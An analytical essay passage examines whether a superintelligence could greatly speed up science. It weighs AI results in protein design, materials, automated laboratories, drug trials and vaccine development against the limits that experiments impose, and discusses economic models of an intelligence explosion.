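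The scenario also requires the superintelligence to design new proteins that work at the first attempt. Protein designers have become much better at this. In tests of BindCraft, a design program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, an average of about 46% of the designs stuck to their intended target. If a device needed ten such proteins and each had an independent 46% chance of working, all ten would work about once in 2,400 attempts. If the superintelligence ordered ten versions of each protein, it would have a 98% chance of getting at least one working version of every protein. But someone would have to test the versions to find out which worked, and the scenario leaves no time for that.

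### Motion and binding

Drug designers often need to know how a protein moves and binds to other molecules, as well as its shape. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. On a standard test, it placed about 76% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, against 52% for an older program that was given the location of the binding site. Its developers also reported that it predicted a closed shape for a protein called cereblon both with and without other molecules bound to it, although cereblon is open when it is alone and closes when certain molecules bind.

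Matthew Masters and two colleagues at the University of Basel tested whether such models had learned why molecules bind. They took a protein that holds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and replaced the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of the contacts that keep ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed ATP in its original position. The models had apparently learned where ATP usually goes in proteins of that kind. This is useful, but it will mislead a designer whose protein is unusual.

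Another group gathered about 2,600 measured combinations of proteins and small molecules that were too recent for the models to have trained on. The models did well when a case resembled something in their training data and much worse when it didn't. Isomorphic Labs said in February 2026 that its newer system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest of these cases. If so, better methods are reducing the need for similar training examples, but outside researchers can't easily check the claim because the system hasn't been released.

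Developers have also made progress on protein motion. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates the range of shapes a protein takes. It learned from simulations and about half a million laboratory measurements of protein stability, so it needed new data as well as a new design. Biologists still check predictions of even a single static shape. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with X-ray data and found serious errors in about 10% of its highest-confidence predictions. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

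### Crystals that may not be new

Chemists looking for new materials have a similar database of known crystals, but they have had more trouble telling whether a prediction is correct. In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which it counted about 380,000 as stable. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. GNoME's neural network learned to estimate energies from existing databases. DeepMind then checked the promising candidates with density functional theory, the approximation physicists also use for band gaps, and retrained the network on the results. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that the method can find real ones.

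On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make predicted materials. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray measurements, and software identified the products and chose what to try next. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

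Chemists challenged both results within months. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked through GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Some of the predicted compounds contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which would make them nearly useless even if they were stable. DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper. It had claimed only that the crystals were stable, which is a much weaker claim than that they were useful.

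The dispute over the A-Lab was about what the robots had actually made. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded that none was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known materials that the software had mistaken for the predicted ones. In the predicted crystals every element has its own set of positions, while in many real crystals two elements share the same positions at random. Calculations of the kind GNoME relied on assume a temperature of absolute zero, where randomness brings no advantage. In a furnace it does. If two elements share a set of positions evenly, mixing lowers the free energy, which determines what is stable at a given temperature, by up to

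k_BT ln 2

per position. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 electronvolts. GNoME's network predicted energies with an average error of about 0.011 electronvolts per atom, so an effect that the calculation left out can easily be larger than the error it was meant to keep small.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The robots showed that they could work through recipes day and night. But when a laboratory makes samples faster than it can correctly identify them, researchers gain knowledge more slowly than the robots make samples.

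A similar problem appeared in later work. In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, which generates designs for crystals with properties a user requests. The researchers requested one with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in China made the proposed compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen and measured 169 gigapascals, which is close to the target. The elements in the sample turned out to share positions, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that other chemists had reported essentially the same compound in 1972. He also found it in MatterGen's training data.

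### A robotic laboratory with a number to improve

Autonomous laboratories do better when the result is easy to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated biology laboratories, reported an experiment with GPT-5 on cell-free protein synthesis. In this technique, biologists take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a liquid with added chemicals for energy and raw materials. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's robots prepared them and measured how much protein each made, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more.

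Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%, from $698 a gram in the best earlier work to $422. If a mixture has 20 ingredients and each can have five concentrations, there are about 10^14 possible mixtures, so the robots would have tried about one in every 2.6 billion. GPT-5 needed some way to pick promising mixtures, as AlphaZero does with chess moves, and it could get part of that from published research.

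GPT-5 had to learn from real reactions, rather than by playing against itself as AlphaZero did, because nobody has complete rules for such a mixture. The project went quickly because hundreds of small reactions can run at once and finish in hours, and because the test protein glows, so an instrument can measure the yield directly. The companies showed the gain for only that protein in one kind of cell-free system, and people still had to prepare and load supplies for the robots. A 40% saving is valuable, but critics can point out that it took 36,000 experiments to achieve, and the result supports a claim about faster optimisation more than one about rapid discovery.

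### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a result closer to what most people mean by discovery. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) says Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary software sorts such data by features a researcher has chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to specify. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000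 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look.

In viruses that infect bacteria, an AI agent found a row of repeated stretches of DNA, each about 200 letters long, next to one of the genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

The agents' combined running time was about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for a person. Anthropic says that an expert would need weeks or months for the same analysis. The agents therefore saved a lot of calendar time mainly because there were so many of them. This illustrates Kurzweil's argument that more computing can find more, at least when the information is already in a database.

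Anthropic's scientists then tested whether the repeats did anything. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they started with data from an experiment, published in 2022, that recorded the RNA in bacteria during a virus infection but did not examine the repeats. The data showed that the repeats produce large numbers of small RNA molecules. The scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and saw the small molecules again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these molecules, or that the system can edit genes.

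A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been working on the same enzymes for four years. He had used Claude for much of that work. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had shared its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experiment. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

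Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first point doesn't contradict his account. He doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic took anything. In emails quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar point in the same article, noting that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

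Mestre's four years and Claude's 21 hours are not comparable, because his four years include a doctorate and the analysis of what he found, while the 21 hours leave out the choice of enzyme family and all the later experiments. If some of his work did reach the model, the 21 hours also depended on that work. But nobody disputes that the repeats were in public databases, or that the RNA they produce was in data from 2022. The episode therefore supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people waste much of the evidence they already have, regardless of who deserves the credit for noticing it.

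Kelly would reply that a strange pattern is not yet an explanation, and the history of CRISPR supports his point. Japanese researchers noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, scientists showed how to use it to cut chosen pieces of DNA in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. AI might have considerably shortened the 25 years before 2012, since part of the work was comparing sequences. Researchers spent much of the next 11 years making the technique work in living cells and testing it in patients.

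### Beginners in a laboratory

People carried out all of Anthropic's experiments, and laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured how far AI advice can make up for a lack of these skills. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time.

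In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The true success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. The AI group did tend to get further through the intermediate steps.

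The results were very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the critics' view that information is only part of what an experimenter needs. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could direct experts or robots instead of beginners. The models were also from mid-2025, and better ones may give better instructions. Robots already do well at repetitive jobs like Ginkgo's. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively, Scripps News reports.

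### One drug from a computer to phase III

In medicine, researchers also have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, a delay that neither skill nor robots can remove. Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further in patient testing than almost any other AI-designed drug. The disease gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue and is usually fatal within a few years. Existing drugs slow it but don't stop it.

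Insilico Medicine, the company developing rentosertib, used one AI system to choose a target in the body and another to design a molecule that would act on it. The first system picked TNIK, a protein that helps pass on signals that cause scarring. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review, reports that this system learned from sources including genetic and chemical data from patients with lung fibrosis, scientific reports and earlier clinical trial results. The second system worked from measurements of TNIK's structure. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that it generated molecules that could form a chemical bond with a particular part of the protein and fill a deep pocket beside it.

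*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers' own account, reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as the usual figure in the industry, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that such figures come from the industry itself. The 18 months also included laboratory chemistry and animal tests, so even this stage did not rely on computation alone.

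Insilico announced its chosen molecule in February 2021. It then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers (phase I), and in 2023 began a small trial in patients (phase IIa). Doctors in China divided 71 patients among three doses and a placebo for 12 weeks. They tracked forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

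The result is promising but very uncertain, because the highest-dose group had 18 patients and the placebo group 17. The trial report in *Nature Medicine* gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in lung capacity of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres in the highest-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 in the placebo group. These imply that the difference between the groups, about 119 millilitres, has an interval of roughly −10 to +250. That interval includes zero, so the drug may do nothing for lung capacity. The review that warns about industry figures calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant and gives it as 98.4 millilitres, but that is the change within the highest-dose group. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo.

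Bexotegrast, another drug for the same disease, shows why doctors wait for larger trials. It also seemed to slow the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial. But in 2025 its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, ended a bigger and longer trial after patients on the drug had more complications of their lung disease than those on the placebo.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in rentosertib's phase III trial had received a dose. The trial will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). If the patients are split evenly between the drug and the placebo, and their results vary as much as those of the earlier patients, the trial will measure the difference between the two groups about three times as precisely as the earlier trial did. Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator,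 expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well.

Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients. According to the data company Norstella, 47% of drugs in phase I passed between 2014 and 2023, as did 28% of those in phase II and 55% of those in phase III, and regulators approved 92% of those submitted for approval. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering phase I about a 6.7% chance of approval. An average drug at rentosertib's stage has about a 51% chance.

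Kurzweil's argument would be much stronger if AI made drugs more likely to succeed, even if each trial took as long as before. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I and 4 of 10 had passed phase II. If those rates held and later stages went as usual, about 18% of the drugs entering trials would reach patients, more than twice the normal share. The phase I result is encouraging and suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. The phase II result is much weaker evidence, because at the ordinary success rate of 28%, four or more of ten drugs would pass by chance about 30% of the time. Phase II is also where researchers usually first learn whether a drug helps against the disease, which depends more on patients' biology than on the molecule's chemistry.

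Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, written when the phase IIa results appeared, says the company has since cut the average time between starting a project and choosing a molecule to 13 months. It adds that none of this matters unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials. Xu estimates that rentosertib could reach patients in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search for a target began. Even if the first 18 months had taken a single day, approval would still not come before 2028.

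## How much faster experiments could become

More thinking will not shorten rentosertib's 52-week trial, but most scientific projects involve less waiting than a drug trial. How much a superintelligence could speed up science depends on how researchers divide their time between thinking and experiments, and on whether better thinking can make experiments quicker or reduce the number needed.

### When only the thinking speeds up

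Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a project needs. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes on experiments, building equipment and waiting. If a computer does the thinking s times faster, the thinking shrinks to p/s of the original total, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side.

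If thinking takes half of a project's time, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking makes it only 2 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the figures are 5.3 and 10.

The century of progress in an hour that Kurzweil describes requires a far higher share, because the century's cell cultures, telescope observations and drug trials would all have to fit into less than an hour.

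The formula assumes that researchers still do the same experiments in the same order. Kelly's critics mostly argue that a superintelligence could find a better plan. If so, the project might finish much sooner than the formula allows.

### Two days of design and eleven months of testing

According to Gigafact, a fact-checking network, the American company Moderna settled on a design for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Gigafact says the company finished the first batch for human trials on 7 February and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, according to New Drug Approvals (2021), a pharmaceutical blog.

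Going from sequence to authorisation took 342 days, and the design took 0.6% of that time. If a computer had produced the design instantly, authorisation would have come on 16 December. The 277 days from the first dose to authorisation made up 81% of the total.

Researchers spent most of those 277 days finding out whether the vaccine worked. In the largest trial, about 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, in two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers waited for some of them to catch the disease. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, an efficacy of 94.1%. With more volunteers, the infections would have come in sooner. But the regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the participants, and adding volunteers would not have shortened that wait.

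The two days leave out a lot of earlier thinking. Scientists had already learned from a related coronavirus how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and Moderna had been developing this type of vaccine for a decade. But much of that earlier work was also experimental, so including it wouldn't necessarily raise the share of time spent thinking.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil uses the Covid-19 vaccine as an example of how quickly medicine can move with the help of computers. Both the design and the testing of the vaccine support him, though in different ways. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Governments and companies got the Covid-19 vaccine done in under a year by overlapping the stages of testing and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether it worked. So the time experiments take is less fixed than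 Kelly suggests, although in this case money and urgency did more to shorten it than intelligence.

If the "digital trials" that Kurzweil forecasts worked, they would remove most of the 277 days. A side effect of these vaccines shows how hard it would be to make such trials work. In 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors found that the vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, at a rate of about 40 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. A trial that vaccinates 15,000 people of all ages will probably not include a single case, and nobody knew enough about the mechanism to program it into a simulated patient. A simulation could still help researchers decide which vaccines deserve a trial.

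### More experiments, and faster ones

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly's essay on thinkism, lists four ways to speed up experiments: do each one faster, do it more efficiently, do many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. It also points out that people often fail to use what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew in one until 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses more than two thousand years before anybody saw a cell through one.

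These examples show that a shortage of ideas can delay an invention by centuries, but not how often this happens, because historians can recognise a missed opportunity only if somebody eventually took it.

The reply's main evidence that experiments themselves can go faster is the Second World War. In six years, engineers produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. *Think Twice* puts the pace of innovation at three or four times the pre-war rate, while admitting that the figure is subjective. A superintelligence could copy itself, work without rest and coordinate its copies better than any wartime laboratory coordinated its staff. But the atomic bomb also needed enormous factories. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, and much less went to the Los Alamos scientists who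 designed the weapon.

Genome sequencing is a better example of faster instruments. An international project took about 13 years, from 1990 to 2003, to read the first human genome. A laboratory can now read one in a day. The slow step was the measuring, which engineers could speed up without cells having to do anything faster.

Other experiments are slow because the process being studied is slow. Kelly's example was a cell's metabolism. *Think Twice* replies that researchers might build chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, and that doctors might repair ageing damage without fully understanding how cells age. Both are possible, but the networks would need the same slow checks against real cells as Kelly's simulations, and doctors would still have to find out whether repaired patients lived longer.

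Running experiments in parallel saves time when they are independent of each other. Ginkgo's robots could test thousands of mixtures this way because they didn't have to finish testing one before starting the next. But a trial of a drug's effects over a year can't be shortened by adding patients. If researchers watch 52 times as many patients for one week each, they collect the same number of patient-weeks but learn nothing about what happens in the eleventh month.

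### Finding one candidate in 1,024

The fourth suggestion, choosing better experiments, depends most directly on intelligence. *Think Twice* supposes that a superintelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would need a thousand to learn. This is realistic in the right circumstances.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about 512 tests on average. A cleverer chemist mixes 512 of them together and tests the mixture. If the bacteria die, the right chemical is in the mixture, and if they survive, it is among the other 512. Testing half of the remaining candidates in the same way leaves 256, and after ten tests only one is left.

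No intelligence can average fewer than ten tests. Each yes-or-no test doubles the number of possible combinations of results, so it takes ten tests to get 1,024 combinations, one for each chemical. A lucky guess may end the search sooner, but a strategy that relies on such guesses needs enough extra tests on other occasions to keep the average at ten or more. In this example, better thinking makes the search about 50 times shorter, and a further millionfold increase in intelligence would not shorten it any more.

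Real tests are usually less informative. If a test gives the answer "yes" with probability q, the average information it provides, in bits, is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

This is 1 bit when q is one half, and less for any other value. If the best available test rules out a tenth of the candidates when the answer is "no" and nine-tenths when it is "yes", it provides 0.47 bits, and the chemist needs at least 21 tests on average. Errors also reduce the information, so a test that splits the candidates evenly but gives the wrong answer one time in ten provides about 0.53 bits, and reliably finding the right chemical takes about 19 tests or more.

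Often candidates can't be tested in groups. The chemicals may react with one another, and a doctor can't give a patient 512 experimental drugs at once to see whether any of them works. Each candidate then needs its own test, and the most a scientist can do by thinking is decide which to test first. That can still save many tests if the scientist already has good reasons to prefer some candidates to others.

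The limit of ten also applies only to yes-or-no tests. An instrument that gives a different reading for each of the 1,024 chemicals would identify the right one in a single measurement, so inventing one may be a better use of intelligence than planning the ten tests.

A laboratory with 1,024 dishes could also test every chemical separately on the same afternoon, with no need to plan mixtures. The chemist who uses mixtures needs only ten dishes, so thinking and equipment can substitute for each other here. But with either method, the chemist still has to wait for the bacteria to die.

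### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the critical book chapter on Kurzweil, Dario Amodei tries to say where such substitution stops. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns to labour, which is the extra output one more worker brings. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

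He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system.

- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals and machinery run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so unpredictable that even a huge increase in computing improves forecasts only slightly.
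- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and the duty not to harm people.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

He adds that some of these limits loosen over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

Amodei then imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates that it would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

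Under the formula for a single project, a project can become ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90% of the time, which is surely not true of most biology. Amodei's estimate doesn't depend on that, because he counts discoveries per year. If a hundred laboratories each finish a ten-year project in the same decade, they make a hundred discoveries, though no project took less than ten years. He thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of biology's progress, and that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another. If he is right, an AI could work on many at once. But a chain of ten discoveries in which each needs the previous one and a year of experiments will still take ten years.

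He gives three reasons to think biology is short of talent. The same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier, and he gives CRISPR as an example. The successful projects were also often small and poorly funded. This is reasonable evidence that more talented researchers would help, but it comes from a list of famous successes. A list of failed projects might include many by talented people who had good ideas and waited years for experiments that didn't work.

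On clinical trials, he argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (effect size)²,

so a drug that is twice as effective can prove itself with a quarter of the patients. Better drugs would therefore make trials smaller, and faster too if the benefit appeared early. He thinks regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. But two months after Moderna's first injection, only the small initial trial had begun, so approval by then would have required a large trial from the start or a willingness to accept much weaker evidence.

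Amodei also predicts that human lifespan could double to about 150 years, but admits in a footnote that it may be hard to know within the decade whether this has happened. An AI could discover a treatment that makes people live to 150, but nobody could confirm this directly until some of them reached that age.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious because he assumes an AI slightly better than the best humans, when it might soon become far better. They also argue that if new tools drive progress in biology, a superintelligence could invent tools that make experiments much faster, such as robots with human dexterity or molecular machines. Amodei replies in another footnote that AI will probably improve itself, but that the same limits will make this matter less than people expect. Neither side can measure how many rounds of experiments are unavoidable. His estimate of 5 to 10 years is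 an informed guess, and a superintelligence would first have to develop the faster tools using the existing slow ones.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a more mathematical argument to reach a similar estimate for technology as a whole. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They say the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold, because each year the systems run about 10 times more efficiently and companies have 2.5 times as much computing to run them on. Once AI matches all human researchers combined, total research effort will therefore grow much faster than it does now.

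Progress won't grow as fast as effort, for two reasons. The easiest ideas go first, so later ones take more work, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model that includes both. If A is the level of technology and S is research effort, the growth rate of technology is

αS^0.75 / A^2.4,

where α is a constant. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade means ten times that rate. To reach it at once, effort has to jump about 21-fold, and to keep it up as ideas get harder, effort then has to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years this multiplies effort by about 600. In their conservative scenario, AI multiplies it by ten million.

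In this version of the model, research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow things down, but argue that they won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best ones. They also say that average progress could be that fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced quickly enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the slowest gains where experiments are expensive or slow.

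That last argument gives Kurzweil little support, because he needs rapid discovery in the sciences that study matter, and a century's worth of new theorems wouldn't produce it.

To estimate the drag from experiments, they replace research effort S with

C^0.7 × P^0.3,

where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. The exponents come from American figures showing that about 70% of research spending goes on labour. If P doesn't grow at all, thinking has to increase about 10,000-fold over the decade, where 600-fold was enough before. That is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

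### How far thinking can replace equipment

Much of their result comes from the form of that equation. It implies that a laboratory could lose 99% of its equipment and make up for the loss with about seven times as much thinking. This trade is plausible for small changes, since a careful chemist wastes fewer samples. It can't hold without limit, because a physicist with only 1% of a particle collider can't run collider experiments, however much thinking goes into them.

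Economists describe such trades with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation has an elasticity of 1. A more general version, with the same 70% and 30% shares today, lets us vary it. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort becomes

1 / (0.3/P + 0.7/C),

with P and C both equal to 1 today. If equipment stays fixed, this is the speed-up formula again, with p equal to 0.7 and C in place of s. Unlimited thinking then raises research effort only 3.3-fold, which in their model makes technology advance about 2.5 times as fast at first, and more slowly later. To get the 600-fold increase, the world would need nearly 190 times as much equipment within ten years, or growth of almost 70% a year.

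With fixed equipment, the ceiling on research effort is about 120-fold if the elasticity is 0.8 and about 50,000-fold if it is 0.9. A century of progress in a decade is therefore possible only in the second case, and only with enough thinking. Nobody has measured the elasticity across the sciences, let alone accurately enough to tell 0.8 from 0.9. It must also vary by field, since equipment matters enormously in particle physics and hardly at all in mathematics. It is probably higher over long periods, because researchers have time to invent methods that need less equipment.

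Several economists think bottlenecks like this are common. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* discusses an argument by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that producing ideas involves many steps, and that automating most of them has a very different effect from automating all of them, because the remaining steps limit the pace. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study the economics of AI, also doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. In a podcast summarised in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they stress that AI will need other innovations and more hardware alongside it, though they also discuss the potential for explosive economic growth.

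In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse include another objection, from the economist Phil Trammell. He argues that as AI researchers multiply, they will first do the work that can happen in parallel, until almost all that remains is experiments that must be done one after another. He suggested modeling progress as depending on the logarithm of research effort. In the original equation, ten million times as much effort makes technology advance about 180,000 times as fast at first, before ideas get harder to find. With the logarithm, it advances about 13 times as fast. That is still just above the tenfold target, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially once they allow for ideas getting harder to find.

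They nevertheless think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their case is stronger because the amount of equipment would not stay fixed. If thinking became almost free, companies could make a lot of money by building more laboratories, and robots could eventually staff them. The speed of this expansion would depend on how quickly people and machines can build things, and more intelligence would only partly help with that.

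### AI research, where chips set the pace

AI research also depends on experiments, but they run on computers, so it is the most favourable case for Kurzweil. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, and newer chips finish each one sooner, while human cells divide no faster than they did a century ago.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other runs that the public never saw.

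In their model, better AI does more research, the research finds more efficient algorithms, and the algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. They set r at 1 because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The number e measures how much better AI raises research effort, and c measures how much better algorithms raise the ability of AI. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and on this scale c is about 6.5. The product is then greater than 1 if e is more than 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI researchers about 15% more productive.

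Their rough estimate of the actual figure, based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work, is about 9% since the launch of AI systems that write code. The product is therefore about 0.6. A 10% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 6% through better AI, then 3.6%, then about 2%, and the total levels off at 25%. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an extreme example of feedback that fades in this way. The first successful office photocopier must have slightly helped its makers design the next one, but it did not lead to accelerating progress in photocopiers. For AI software, they had put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even.

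Cunningham and colleagues stress that their estimate is very uncertain and that the feedback appears to be getting stronger. The result also depends heavily on r. One estimate they list is that algorithms' efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would already be above it. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. AI companies have data that would resolve much of this uncertainty, but they publish little of it.

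The biggest gap in the evidence is again about substitution. If the number of AI researchers grows faster than the supply of chips, they will have to wait for their experiments to run. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the paper, earlier tried to measure how well thinking can replace experimental computing in AI companies. The two were good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but hardly substituted for each other at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues describe these findings as inconclusive.

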